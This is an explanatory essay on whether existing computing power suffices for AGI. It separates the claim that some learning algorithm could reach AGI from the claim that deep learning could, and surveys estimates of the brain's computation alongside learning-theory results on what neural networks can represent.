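# Enough Computing Power for General Intelligence: Some Learning Algorithm or Deep Learning in Particular?

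## What are the two claims, and how do they differ?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can learn and do nearly all the cognitive work people can. Since the 1950s, researchers have argued over how much computing power AGI would need and whether existing machines already have it. The argument is hard to follow because "we have enough computing power for AGI" can mean two things. The first claim is that existing hardware is enough for some learning algorithm, perhaps one nobody has thought of yet, to reach AGI. The second is that it is enough for deep learning, the family of methods behind almost all of today's leading AI systems, to do so. A person can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, but writers regularly offer evidence for one as if it were evidence for the other.

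### Compute, learning and deep learning

Compute is the amount of calculation that a system uses or has available. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and measure hardware speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the calculation a developer uses once to produce a system, while running compute is the calculation the finished system needs each second in use. The highest public estimate for a training run is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. This estimate comes from Our World in Data, which used a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. About half of the notable models in that database, including many of the newest, have no compute figure, so the true record may be higher. Epoch AI (2026) finds that training compute for the leading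 language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data or experience into the ability to do tasks that nobody programmed it to do. Deep learning is one kind, and it uses a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in many layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a simple function of the sum. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training, the computer feeds in examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this process, called gradient descent, a great many times.

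A large language model (LLM) is a deep network that first learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text, using an enormous amount of writing. Developers then train it further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Most LLMs use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that lets the model relate all the earlier parts of a text to one another when predicting what comes next.

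### The same budget, two sets of methods

Fix a budget B, a stated number of FLOP. The two claims are then:

- **Hardware sufficiency:** there exists a learning algorithm that reaches AGI within B.
- **Deep-learning sufficiency:** there exists a deep-learning system that reaches AGI within B.

The two claims are that a compute budget B is enough for some learning algorithm to reach AGI (hardware sufficiency) and that B is enough for some deep-learning system to do so (deep-learning sufficiency). They differ only in which methods count. Let C_any be the least compute with which any learning algorithm could reach AGI, and C_deep the least with which a deep-learning system could, counted as infinite if none ever could. Every deep-learning system is a learning algorithm, so C_any cannot be larger than C_deep. Deep-learning sufficiency therefore entails hardware sufficiency, since a budget that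 covers C_deep also covers C_any. The reverse does not follow, because B may be enough to cover C_any but not C_deep.

A small search problem has the same structure. Suppose you have to find a word in an alphabetical list of a million entries in at most 100 steps, where each step looks at one entry. Reading from the top would cover only one ten-thousandth of the list. Binary search looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the word, and repeats this on what remains. It needs about twenty steps, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. So 100 steps are enough to find the word, but not by reading in order.

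Someone who knows only how to read in order could measure how her success rate rises with the number of steps (0.01% of searches succeed at 100 steps, 0.02% at 200), extend the trend in a straight line, and conclude that guaranteed success takes a million steps. That would be exactly right for her own method, but it would overestimate what the task requires by a factor of about 50,000.

Binary search is faster only because the list is in alphabetical order, and it would be useless on a shuffled list. More generally, under the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, no single learning algorithm or search strategy works best on every problem. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the theorem to argue against the idea of a truly general AI. The theorem does count against generality over all conceivable problems,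 but an AGI has to handle only the kinds of work people do, and for that work one method could still need far less computing power than another.

In ordinary computing, too, one method can be far slower than another at the same task. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, points out that a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, or take orders of magnitude longer by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor and having it do the multiplication. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a PC a thousand times faster, although less exact imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

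John McCarthy (2007), one of the founders of AI research, argued in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that whenever computers need a great deal of calculation to do as well as people, their designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. His example was chess, where human players divide a position into parts and analyse those first. Chess programs could not do this and compensated with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times as much in the case of IBM's Deep Blue.

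### What "enough" depends on

Neither claim is definitely true or false until we say whether the computing power is for training an AGI or for running it. Byrnes treats these separately, because enough for one may not be enough for the other. From a comparison with the brain, he estimates that running an AGI takes at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and he gives 75% odds that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 would be enough. A person takes about twenty years to become a competent engineer, so the brain's "training" takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the adult's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has estimated that the same ratio might be several hundred million for AI. Byrnes thinks that estimate extrapolates from language models.

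The answer depends on which ratio one uses. A year at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training would then take about 6 × 10²² FLOP with the human ratio, or around 10³⁰ with Karnofsky's, which are respectively about 15,000 times less and a thousand times more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the discrepancy beyond remarking that different algorithms are different, but that remark is close to the main point, because someone who accepts the first figure is picturing a learner like the brain, and someone who accepts the second is picturing one like an LLM.

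A FLOP figure also leaves out the other things a learner needs. An algorithm might stay within B and still fail because it needs more text than people have ever written, more physical practice than a robot could get in a century, or more memory than the computer has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, a 1982 computer chip. Byrnes doubts this, partly because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he thinks is too little to hold what such a system would have to know.

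Both claims also depend on what AGI means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It adds that when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. People still disagree now that systems are much stronger. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, among those who have speculated that some current models already amount to a kind of AGI, and cites others who deny that anyone will ever reach it. If a current LLM does qualify, both claims are already true of the compute that went into it.

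A lower standard for AGI can come with a higher estimate of the computing power needed, if the people estimating have a less efficient algorithm in mind. Byrnes set a high standard, the ability to invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median estimate from 108 people for running an AGI at human parity was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than a thousand times Byrnes's figure, although he says the Metaculus test was much easier to pass. One explanation he considers is that a huge language model might pass the easier test by brute force, while the harder test requires new ideas that would also let the system run on much less computing power.

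### Whether anyone will find it

Hardware is sufficient if a suitable algorithm exists, even if nobody knows it. Binary search would have worked on a sorted list before anyone had thought of it. A third claim, findability, is that by a given year people, or machines working for them, will discover an algorithm that reaches AGI within B.

Several people have been confident that the hardware was sufficient without having an algorithm to offer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) judged that getting a machine to pass as human in a typed conversation was mainly a problem of programming. He thought machines probably did not need to be any faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people might write the whole program in fifty years. He preferred to build a "child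 machine" with little in it and then teach it. This required a learning algorithm that he did not yet have, and he expected to arrive at a good one by trying one design after another.

McCarthy took the same view more than half a century later. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". He reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky would not be surprised if humans eventually got AGI to run on a 1995 home computer, but he does not know whether getting close would take a hundred years or a thousand.

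Others have tried to get from the hardware to a date. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out an argument of which they found versions in the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge:

1. Within several decades, processing power greater than that of the human brain will be cheap.
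2. If such power is cheap, someone will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. Therefore there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

The second premise is a claim about findability, and it is the one critics usually dispute. In a blog post about the same work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg conceded to them that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He thought progress might depend on rare insights that extra researchers cannot speed up. But he also noted that better hardware helps by allowing larger datasets and making it possible to search for new algorithms. Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition came two years later, from decades-old ideas and graphics chips that had only recently become fast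 enough to try them at scale. Hardware and findability are logically separate, but in practice one can affect the other.

Whether anyone can find the right system matters for deep-learning sufficiency too. Thousands of people know how to do deep learning, but the system that would reach AGI may have a design or training method that none of them has tried. Only a much stronger claim, that today's methods will reach AGI if developers scale them up, would remove the need for discovery.

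### From any program to the language model

Deep learning is in the middle of a series of nested classes. Most of the examples for the two outermost classes come from McCarthy's survey.

| Class | Members that fall outside the next class |
|---|---|
| Any program | Deep Blue; MYCIN, a system from 1974 that diagnosed blood infections using knowledge taken from experts |
| Learning algorithms | Genetic programming, which breeds programs and keeps the fittest; programs that learn laws expressed in logic |
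| Neural networks that learn | Networks that learn by simulated evolution; the brain, if living networks count |
| Many-layered networks trained by gradient descent (deep learning) | The network in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself |
| Transformers | Transformers for recognising images |
| LLMs | None: this is the innermost class |

The nesting is not exact. Some language models use designs other than the transformer, and many working systems combine deep learning with other methods. AlphaZero combines its network with a conventional search through possible moves, and an LLM may use a calculator or a web browser. If the first AGI were a deep network coupled to a logic engine, people would disagree about whether deep learning had been enough.

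If an LLM reached AGI within B, that would show that B is enough for transformers, for deep learning and for learning algorithms in general, because each category includes the one before it. Proof that a category can't reach AGI within B would extend only to the categories inside it. If no neural network could do it, then no LLM could, but if every LLM failed, some other deep network might still succeed.

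Many disputes about "deep learning" concern only the innermost class, or the two innermost. Undark's *The Long Uncertain Road to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) described a camp of researchers who believed that transformers would inevitably lead to AGI and that the remaining work was to make them bigger and faster. Sceptics have mostly replied to that position. Scott Alexander observes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that well-known critics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong with LLMs or transformers, and that LeCun thinks the first AGIs may well come from within deep learning. A critic can reject LLMs in this way and still accept deep-learning sufficiency, so it would be wrong to report that he "thinks deep learning has failed".

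### The possible positions, and two bad inferences

If B is at least as large as C_deep, both claims are true. If B lies between C_any and C_deep, only hardware sufficiency is true, meaning that the right algorithm would reach AGI on existing machines but deep learning would not. If B is smaller than C_any, neither is true. Nobody can consistently accept the claim about deep learning and reject hardware sufficiency, but one can be confident of hardware sufficiency and undecided about deep learning.

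The burden of proof differs greatly between these positions. Byrnes mentions people who think AGI will never happen because running it on chips would take an impossible amount of computation and electricity. To prove this, they would have to show that every possible algorithm would need too much, including those nobody has imagined. Someone who believes in hardware sufficiency needs only one example, usually the brain, provided they can estimate how much computation it does.

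The middle position also has a mild form and a severe one. In the mild form, C_deep is finite but larger than today's compute budgets. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a thousandfold shortfall would disappear in a little over four years. In the severe form, C_deep is infinite, so no amount of compute would be enough. Two people who agree that deep learning is not enough at present may therefore expect very different things from the next decade.

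If hardware matches the brain's computing power, that is evidence about C_any, since the brain runs some learning algorithm. The common inference that bigger networks will therefore reach general intelligence is about C_deep, and it needs a further premise that deep learning does not need much more compute than the brain's own method. Byrnes denies this premise in another essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. He thinks the brain's algorithm is fundamentally different in type from a deep network, so he sees no reason to expect the two to follow the same scaling laws, the measured formulas for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. Alexander comes closer to supplying the premise when he writes that AGI will probably use deep learning because it seems a reasonable way to put the brain's learning algorithms onto computers, though he grants that the two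 are not exactly analogous. The inference then depends on how much extra compute the difference requires, which cannot be determined by comparing processing speeds.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that AGI is far off because LLMs will stall. LLMs are only one class of deep networks, and even if they do stall, another deep network or a different kind of learner might reach AGI on the same machines. The conclusion follows only if a replacement will be hard to find, which amounts to denying findability for the near future and needs its own evidence. Alexander rejects the inference on this ground. He asks how much of a new paradigm AGI needs, and he expects that any company willing to bet on a new one could quickly give it the computing power already built up for LLMs. McCarthy's view that nobody can predict when the fundamental ideas will come doesn't support the argument either, since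 it gives no more reason to expect them late than soon.

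## How much computing power does the human brain suggest is enough?

The human brain is the main evidence for hardware sufficiency. It is a general learner with finite resources, about 1,500 cubic centimetres of tissue running on about 20 watts. If a computer would need N FLOP/s to do everything the brain does, then at least one learning algorithm, the brain's own, runs within N, and any machine faster than that is fast enough. This assumes that a computer can in principle do what a brain does, which most people on both sides of this dispute accept. N is only an upper limit on the computing power required, because some other algorithm might need less.

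N is hard to estimate because neurons do not perform floating-point operations that could be counted. Estimates run from 10¹² to more than 10²¹ operations per second, a billionfold range, and whether a person thinks today's hardware is enough depends largely on which estimate she accepts.

### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec made the first well-known estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that as a student of John McCarthy's in the early 1970s, he was trying to get a computer to see in three dimensions. McCarthy thought the computers of the day were fast enough, but Moravec's mainframe, which ran about a million instructions per second, could not do even simple stereo vision in real time. In another essay, *ripples and puddles*, he says this kind of view can seem plausible for reasoning but calls it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in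 megabytes of raw data every second.

Moravec first compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second. His better-known estimate, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He reasoned that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

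The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. He also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because Moravec would probably have found a tenth or a hundredth plausible too.

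Moravec then extended the historical fall in the price of computation and predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s. This was a good forecast of speed, since Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card from 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, although an instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same. The forecast was poor for memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and the card has 24 gigabytes, about four thousand times less. He expected intelligence to come later than the hardware, and in *Rise of the Robots* he gave 2050 as the date by which robots with computers of this speed would start to rival people.

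### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough study is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than thirty experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares this to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by counting the bricks in an old one, the only bridge known to cross the river. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but fewer might also be enough.

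Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of the brain's parts. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Each spike travels to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other neurons, and there makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse adds that synapse's strength to a running total, which costs about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to a hundred in case the real process is more complicated:

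- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second
- 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith separately estimates the computing power needed to determine whether each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, the total is also 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks learning, which mostly means changes in the synapses, plausibly fits within the same range, though he is less sure of this. He accepts that slower chemical signals and signalling by cells other than neurons may matter for what the brain can do, but doubts that they add much to the computing power required, because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

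The functional method, like Moravec's, starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith's main example is image recognition. A deep network of the time needed about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, so classifying ten pictures per second, roughly the human rate, takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, fully matching people would take a hundred times more computation, and the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. This gives between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He describes his inputs as "very made-up". Deep networks that predict the retina's output give a higher estimate, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but he suspects that they use far more computation than the retina's job requires.

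A third method uses the minimum energy that Landauer's principle, a law of physics, requires to erase one bit of information. A perfect computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations per second if each erased a single bit, or about 10²¹ with 8-bit arithmetic. The brain's operations may be quite unlike FLOPs, so this figure does not strictly limit what a computer would need, but several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

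Carlsmith only briefly discusses the fourth method, which uses communication. The research group AI Impacts compared the traffic across the brain's synapses with the traffic inside supercomputers, and estimated that supercomputers with as much traffic as the brain typically have 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This estimate is not fully independent of the mechanistic method, because both start from the same count of spikes through synapses, and an error in that count would make both wrong.

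Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He cautions that he is not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. His estimates assume a computer with enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its arithmetic units busy. They cover only running a system that already has the right software, which he says "may be very hard to create".

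### Could one gaming card be enough?

Steven Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method but gets a lower estimate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that 10¹⁴ is a much better count of synapses than 10¹⁵. The larger number seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk and from a calculation that assumes every neuron has as many connections as the large cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He also prefers the lower firing rate and one FLOP per spike, so his total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

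He would reduce the estimate by another factor of about 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly instead of imitating neurons. He does not justify the size of that factor, but the rest of his case does not depend on it. Even without that reduction, the top of his range is 10¹⁴, which is about what one RTX 4090 can do.

Byrnes estimates memory in a more unusual way, by comparing the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge a large language model has, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities. GPT-3 could probably be compressed to 100 gigabytes, and he thinks it holds about a hundred times more of this knowledge than any person. A tenth of the cortex would therefore store about one gigabyte, and the whole cortex about ten gigabytes, or a little under 100 billion bits.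 At that size, the brain would use a thousand synapses to store each bit. Byrnes finds this believable because synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in many calculations may need many synapses.

In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That much data would not fit in the graphics card's own memory, but Byrnes kept his 75% odds that one gaming PC would be enough, saying he had left room for errors of this size.

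Byrnes worries most that researchers may never find some principle that makes the brain efficient, and will make up for it with scale. His doubt is about whether they will find the principle, not whether the hardware is sufficient. He expects AGI to come from a different paradigm than LLMs (*Foom & Doom 1*), and is not assuming that a deep network could match the brain on one card.

### A lifetime of calculation

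These figures are for running a mind. The counterpart of training compute is all the computation a brain does over a lifetime. A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds, so if her brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it has done 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP in total, including all its learning. Ajeya Cotra used a figure like this as the lowest of her biological anchors.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of a lifetime of human brain computation. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10²⁶, or about 940 lifetimes. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, the largest runs a year earlier would have been near 2 × 10²⁶, or about 200 lifetimes. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, developers therefore use far more computation to train a single model than a brain performs during a human upbringing. A learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's would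 have plenty of compute for training.

The comparison does not show that deep learning is such an algorithm. Someone who denies that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI can accept all these numbers and conclude that deep learning uses compute less efficiently than the brain.

An estimate based on a lifetime of learning also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) doubts that this matters much, because the human genome holds only billions of bits, many of them repetitive, which is too little to store the results of an enormous computation. But a short message can still be hard to find. A safe's combination is only a few digits long, yet a thief may need thousands of tries to get it. The size of the genome suggests that a good starting design would be easy to write down, not that it would be easy to discover. Evolution's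 work therefore affects how hard the design is to find, not whether the hardware is sufficient.

Time may limit learning more than computing power does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that people learn most skills in sequence, by acting and seeing what happens. A robot chef that improves its recipe after every soufflé has to wait for each one to bake, however fast its processor is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think developers might get around this by having many robots learn at once and pooling the results, or by using simulations. They estimate a 40% chance that such a method will be found by 2043, assuming the other algorithms exist by then.

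### Do neurons compute more than this?

Everything so far depends on a low value of N. In a 2015 essay, the deep learning researcher Tim Dettmers put the brain at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure, and called that a lower bound. His main reason was dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, which strengthen signals on neighbouring branches, though older models represented them as passive cables. Dettmers concluded that a single neuron works much like a convolutional network, a deep network that passes small filters over an image, and his estimate assigns such filters to the brain's neurons. For Purkinje cells, the largest neurons in the cerebellum at the back of the brain, each filter covers 10 × 1,000 × 5 values. He left out the proteins and genes that also change how a neuron behaves, and expected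 that including them would raise the estimate.

Some of Dettmers's 10²¹ comes from the model he chose. He says another technique can reproduce the same electrical activity with much less computation, but he preferred his because it can learn. He also says almost all the computation in his estimate happens in the cerebellum, while the cortex carries out almost all the important functions. Byrnes thinks the entire cerebellum is a workaround for how slowly neurons pass signals along, a problem chips don't have. If Byrnes is right, a computer could leave out most of the computation in Dettmers's estimate.

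Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach 10²⁰ to 10²¹ in a different way, by raising a figure of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ by five orders of magnitude. Three of these come from an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained a deep network to predict the output of one cortical neuron and found that it took about 1,000 artificial neurons and hundreds of thousands of parameters. The other two come from counting every time a neuron could fire, about a hundred times per second, instead of only the times it does. They argue that a neuron also computes when it doesn't fire, so counting only spikes is like measuring a computer file by counting only the 1s.

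The point about timing applies only partly to Carlsmith. He counts computation at synapses per spike, but his separate allowance for the decision to fire does not depend on how often the neuron fires. He also considered the experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, and agreed that it could imply about 10²¹ for the whole brain. The experiment is the best evidence for a high figure, but it measures how large a deep network has to be to imitate a neuron. Imitating a neuron can take much more computation than the neuron contributes to thought, just as simulating a pocket calculator's transistors takes far more than multiplying two numbers. Byrnes finds it plausible that what dendrites do in the cortex amounts to "just some ANDs and ORs", which would take well under one FLOP per spike.

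Proteins and genes are a weaker reason for a high figure. They affect what neurons do, but Dettmers himself describes them as suited to demands that change over minutes or hours. A process that updates once a minute can use sixty times as many FLOP per update as one that updates every second and require the same FLOP/s.

The table shows how much depends on this disagreement.

| Estimate | FLOP/s to run | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | GPT-6 Astra's training compute, in lifetimes |
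|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec; Byrnes (upper limit) | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 9,400 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 940 |
| Carlsmith, top of the mechanistic range | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 9 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ | about 1/100 to 1/1,000 |
| Dettmers (lower limit) | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | about 1/1,000 |

The break-even point is a brain of about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's mechanistic range lies entirely below it, and both sceptical estimates lie above it.

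Even if the sceptics are right about how much computing power the brain uses, they have not shown that every algorithm needs as much. Dettmers argues that because brains use so much energy, natural selection must have made them about as efficient as they can be. He adds that the claim that people will find something better is unfalsifiable until they do. He has a point, because no failed attempt could refute the claim that a better algorithm exists. But natural selection had to work with slow cells and a limited food supply, could not start again from a fresh design, and was not selecting for science or programming. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observed that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess much better than any human. Christiano thought nobody knows how much of the brain's computation is needed for science, though he did not expect science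 to be as easy as chess. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also concede the uncertainty, calling the compute requirements of AGI an entirely open question and allowing that it might need a ten-thousandth of what the brain uses.

### Memory, energy and slower chips

A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. The RTX 4090 can fetch about 10¹² bytes per second, so it reaches its top speed only if it uses each byte more than eighty times, as it does when multiplying large blocks of numbers together. It would not reach that speed running a network like the brain, where a spike uses each synapse's strength only once. A commenter on Byrnes's essay calculated that fetching the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 100 of these cards, even though one card could do the arithmetic.

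Byrnes answers that the brain's useful knowledge is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests. If it comes to 10 gigabytes, the card can read through all of it 100 times per second, and most of it is not in use at any moment. The commenter replied that compressed memory takes more calculation to use, which is true of many data structures, and they did not settle the disagreement. The answer matters a lot for whether AGI could run on a gaming PC, but much less for whether it could run in a data centre. Even Moravec's 100 terabytes would fit in the combined memory of about 1,250 H100s, the AI chips Nvidia was selling in 2023.

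Dettmers has since made the movement of data central to his case. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argued from what he calls the physical reality of computation. He defended this view against Dan Fu of the AI company Together AI on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where he named memory movement as a limit on progress. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu maintains that current chips are vastly underused and that designing software and hardware together will bring the next order of magnitude in performance. His argument supports the claim that *existing* hardware is enough, since it is about chips that people already own. A reader of Dettmers's essay objected that it ignores analog hardware, which might be far more efficient, but that objection does not show that existing hardware is enough. Dettmers (2026), in *dlab Open Source Week*, now argues that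 university labs with few chips will do the most exciting research of the next decade, partly because AI agents have cut a year's engineering to weeks or days.

His 2015 forecasts of computer speed have not held up well. He estimated that the fastest supercomputer of 2013 could manage 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in practice, and expected machines to reach 10²¹, his figure for the brain, in 2037 at the earliest and more probably around 2078. He thought deep learning would do worse, because it depends so heavily on moving data between machines. If the training of GPT-6 Astra took about four months, its hardware averaged nearly 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about a tenth of his figure for the brain. The two speeds are not strictly comparable, since deep learning uses less precise arithmetic than the benchmark he relied on, but the gap has narrowed much faster than he expected.

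The argument from energy and cost also depends on N. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that an H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of useful work, so an AGI that needed 10²¹ FLOP/s would require a million of them. Renting the chips would cost about $2.5 million per hour at 2023 prices, and the electricity alone would cost about $100,000 per hour. A hundred million such AGIs would use about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an AGI would need one chip, which rents for $2.50 an hour and uses ten cents' worth of electricity in that time. Byrnes notes that a machine using a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would cost only about $2 an hour to power. Cost and energy therefore add no independent reason, beyond the complexity of neurons, to think the hardware falls short.

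Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also ask a different question, which is whether AI will do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They say explicitly that an expensive superhuman AGI would not count, but one that cost $2.5 million an hour would still prove that the hardware was sufficient.

Their case that better chips will not close the gap is fairly strong. In the roughly three years between Nvidia's A100 and H100, transistor density rose by only half, and the price per transistor did not fall. They expect the amount of computation a dollar buys to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 over fifteen years, but their estimate of the brain requires a factor of at least 100,000. More recent evidence supports this: Anderson (2026), in *The Reticle Limit*, puts the real hardware improvement at 47% for one advance in AI chips marketed as thirtyfold. Training compute has grown much faster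 than this, mostly because companies buy more chips, which they cannot keep doing forever.

If the brain needs 10¹⁵ or even 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, today's machines are already fast enough, so slow progress in hardware is no argument against hardware sufficiency. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not rely on better chips anyway. They are more than 99% sure that if AI matches the cost of human labour by 2043, it will be because someone has found a way to build AGI with far less computation than the brain uses.

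## Does learning theory let us move from "some algorithm" to "deep learning"?

The brain gives us a reason to think that some learning algorithm can reach AGI on existing hardware. A quick argument for extending this to deep learning is that neural networks can compute anything, including the brain's algorithm, so deep learning must be enough if any algorithm is.

"Neural networks can compute anything" might mean that for every function there is a network that computes it, that a network can run every program, or that training can find the right network from examples. Mathematicians have proved versions of all three. Only the third is about learning, and its proven version supports the move from "some algorithm" to "deep learning" much less than it seems to.

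### Representing a function, running a program, finding the weights

George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved universal approximation around 1989. They showed that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as you like, if the layer is wide enough. But the layer may have to be impractically wide. One crude method uses a unit for every possible input, which amounts to a lookup table. For inputs of 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, the table would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

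Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, cite a more useful version, in which a network with on the order of T² units can represent any yes-or-no function that a computer can work out in T steps. So a network of finite and perhaps manageable size could represent whatever the brain computes. But for a calculation of 10¹⁵ steps, T² is 10³⁰ units, though tighter constructions need fewer.

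A system is Turing-complete if it can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1992 that certain recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, are Turing-complete, and Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved the same for the transformer in 2019. Both proofs assume arithmetic with unlimited precision, which is a heavy idealisation. The recurrent networks, for instance, store their memory in the digits of a unit's value, using as many digits as the program needs. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, is also Turing-complete. Some starting pattern of cells would therefore run the brain's algorithm, but nobody takes this as evidence that the Game of Life is a promising route to AGI.

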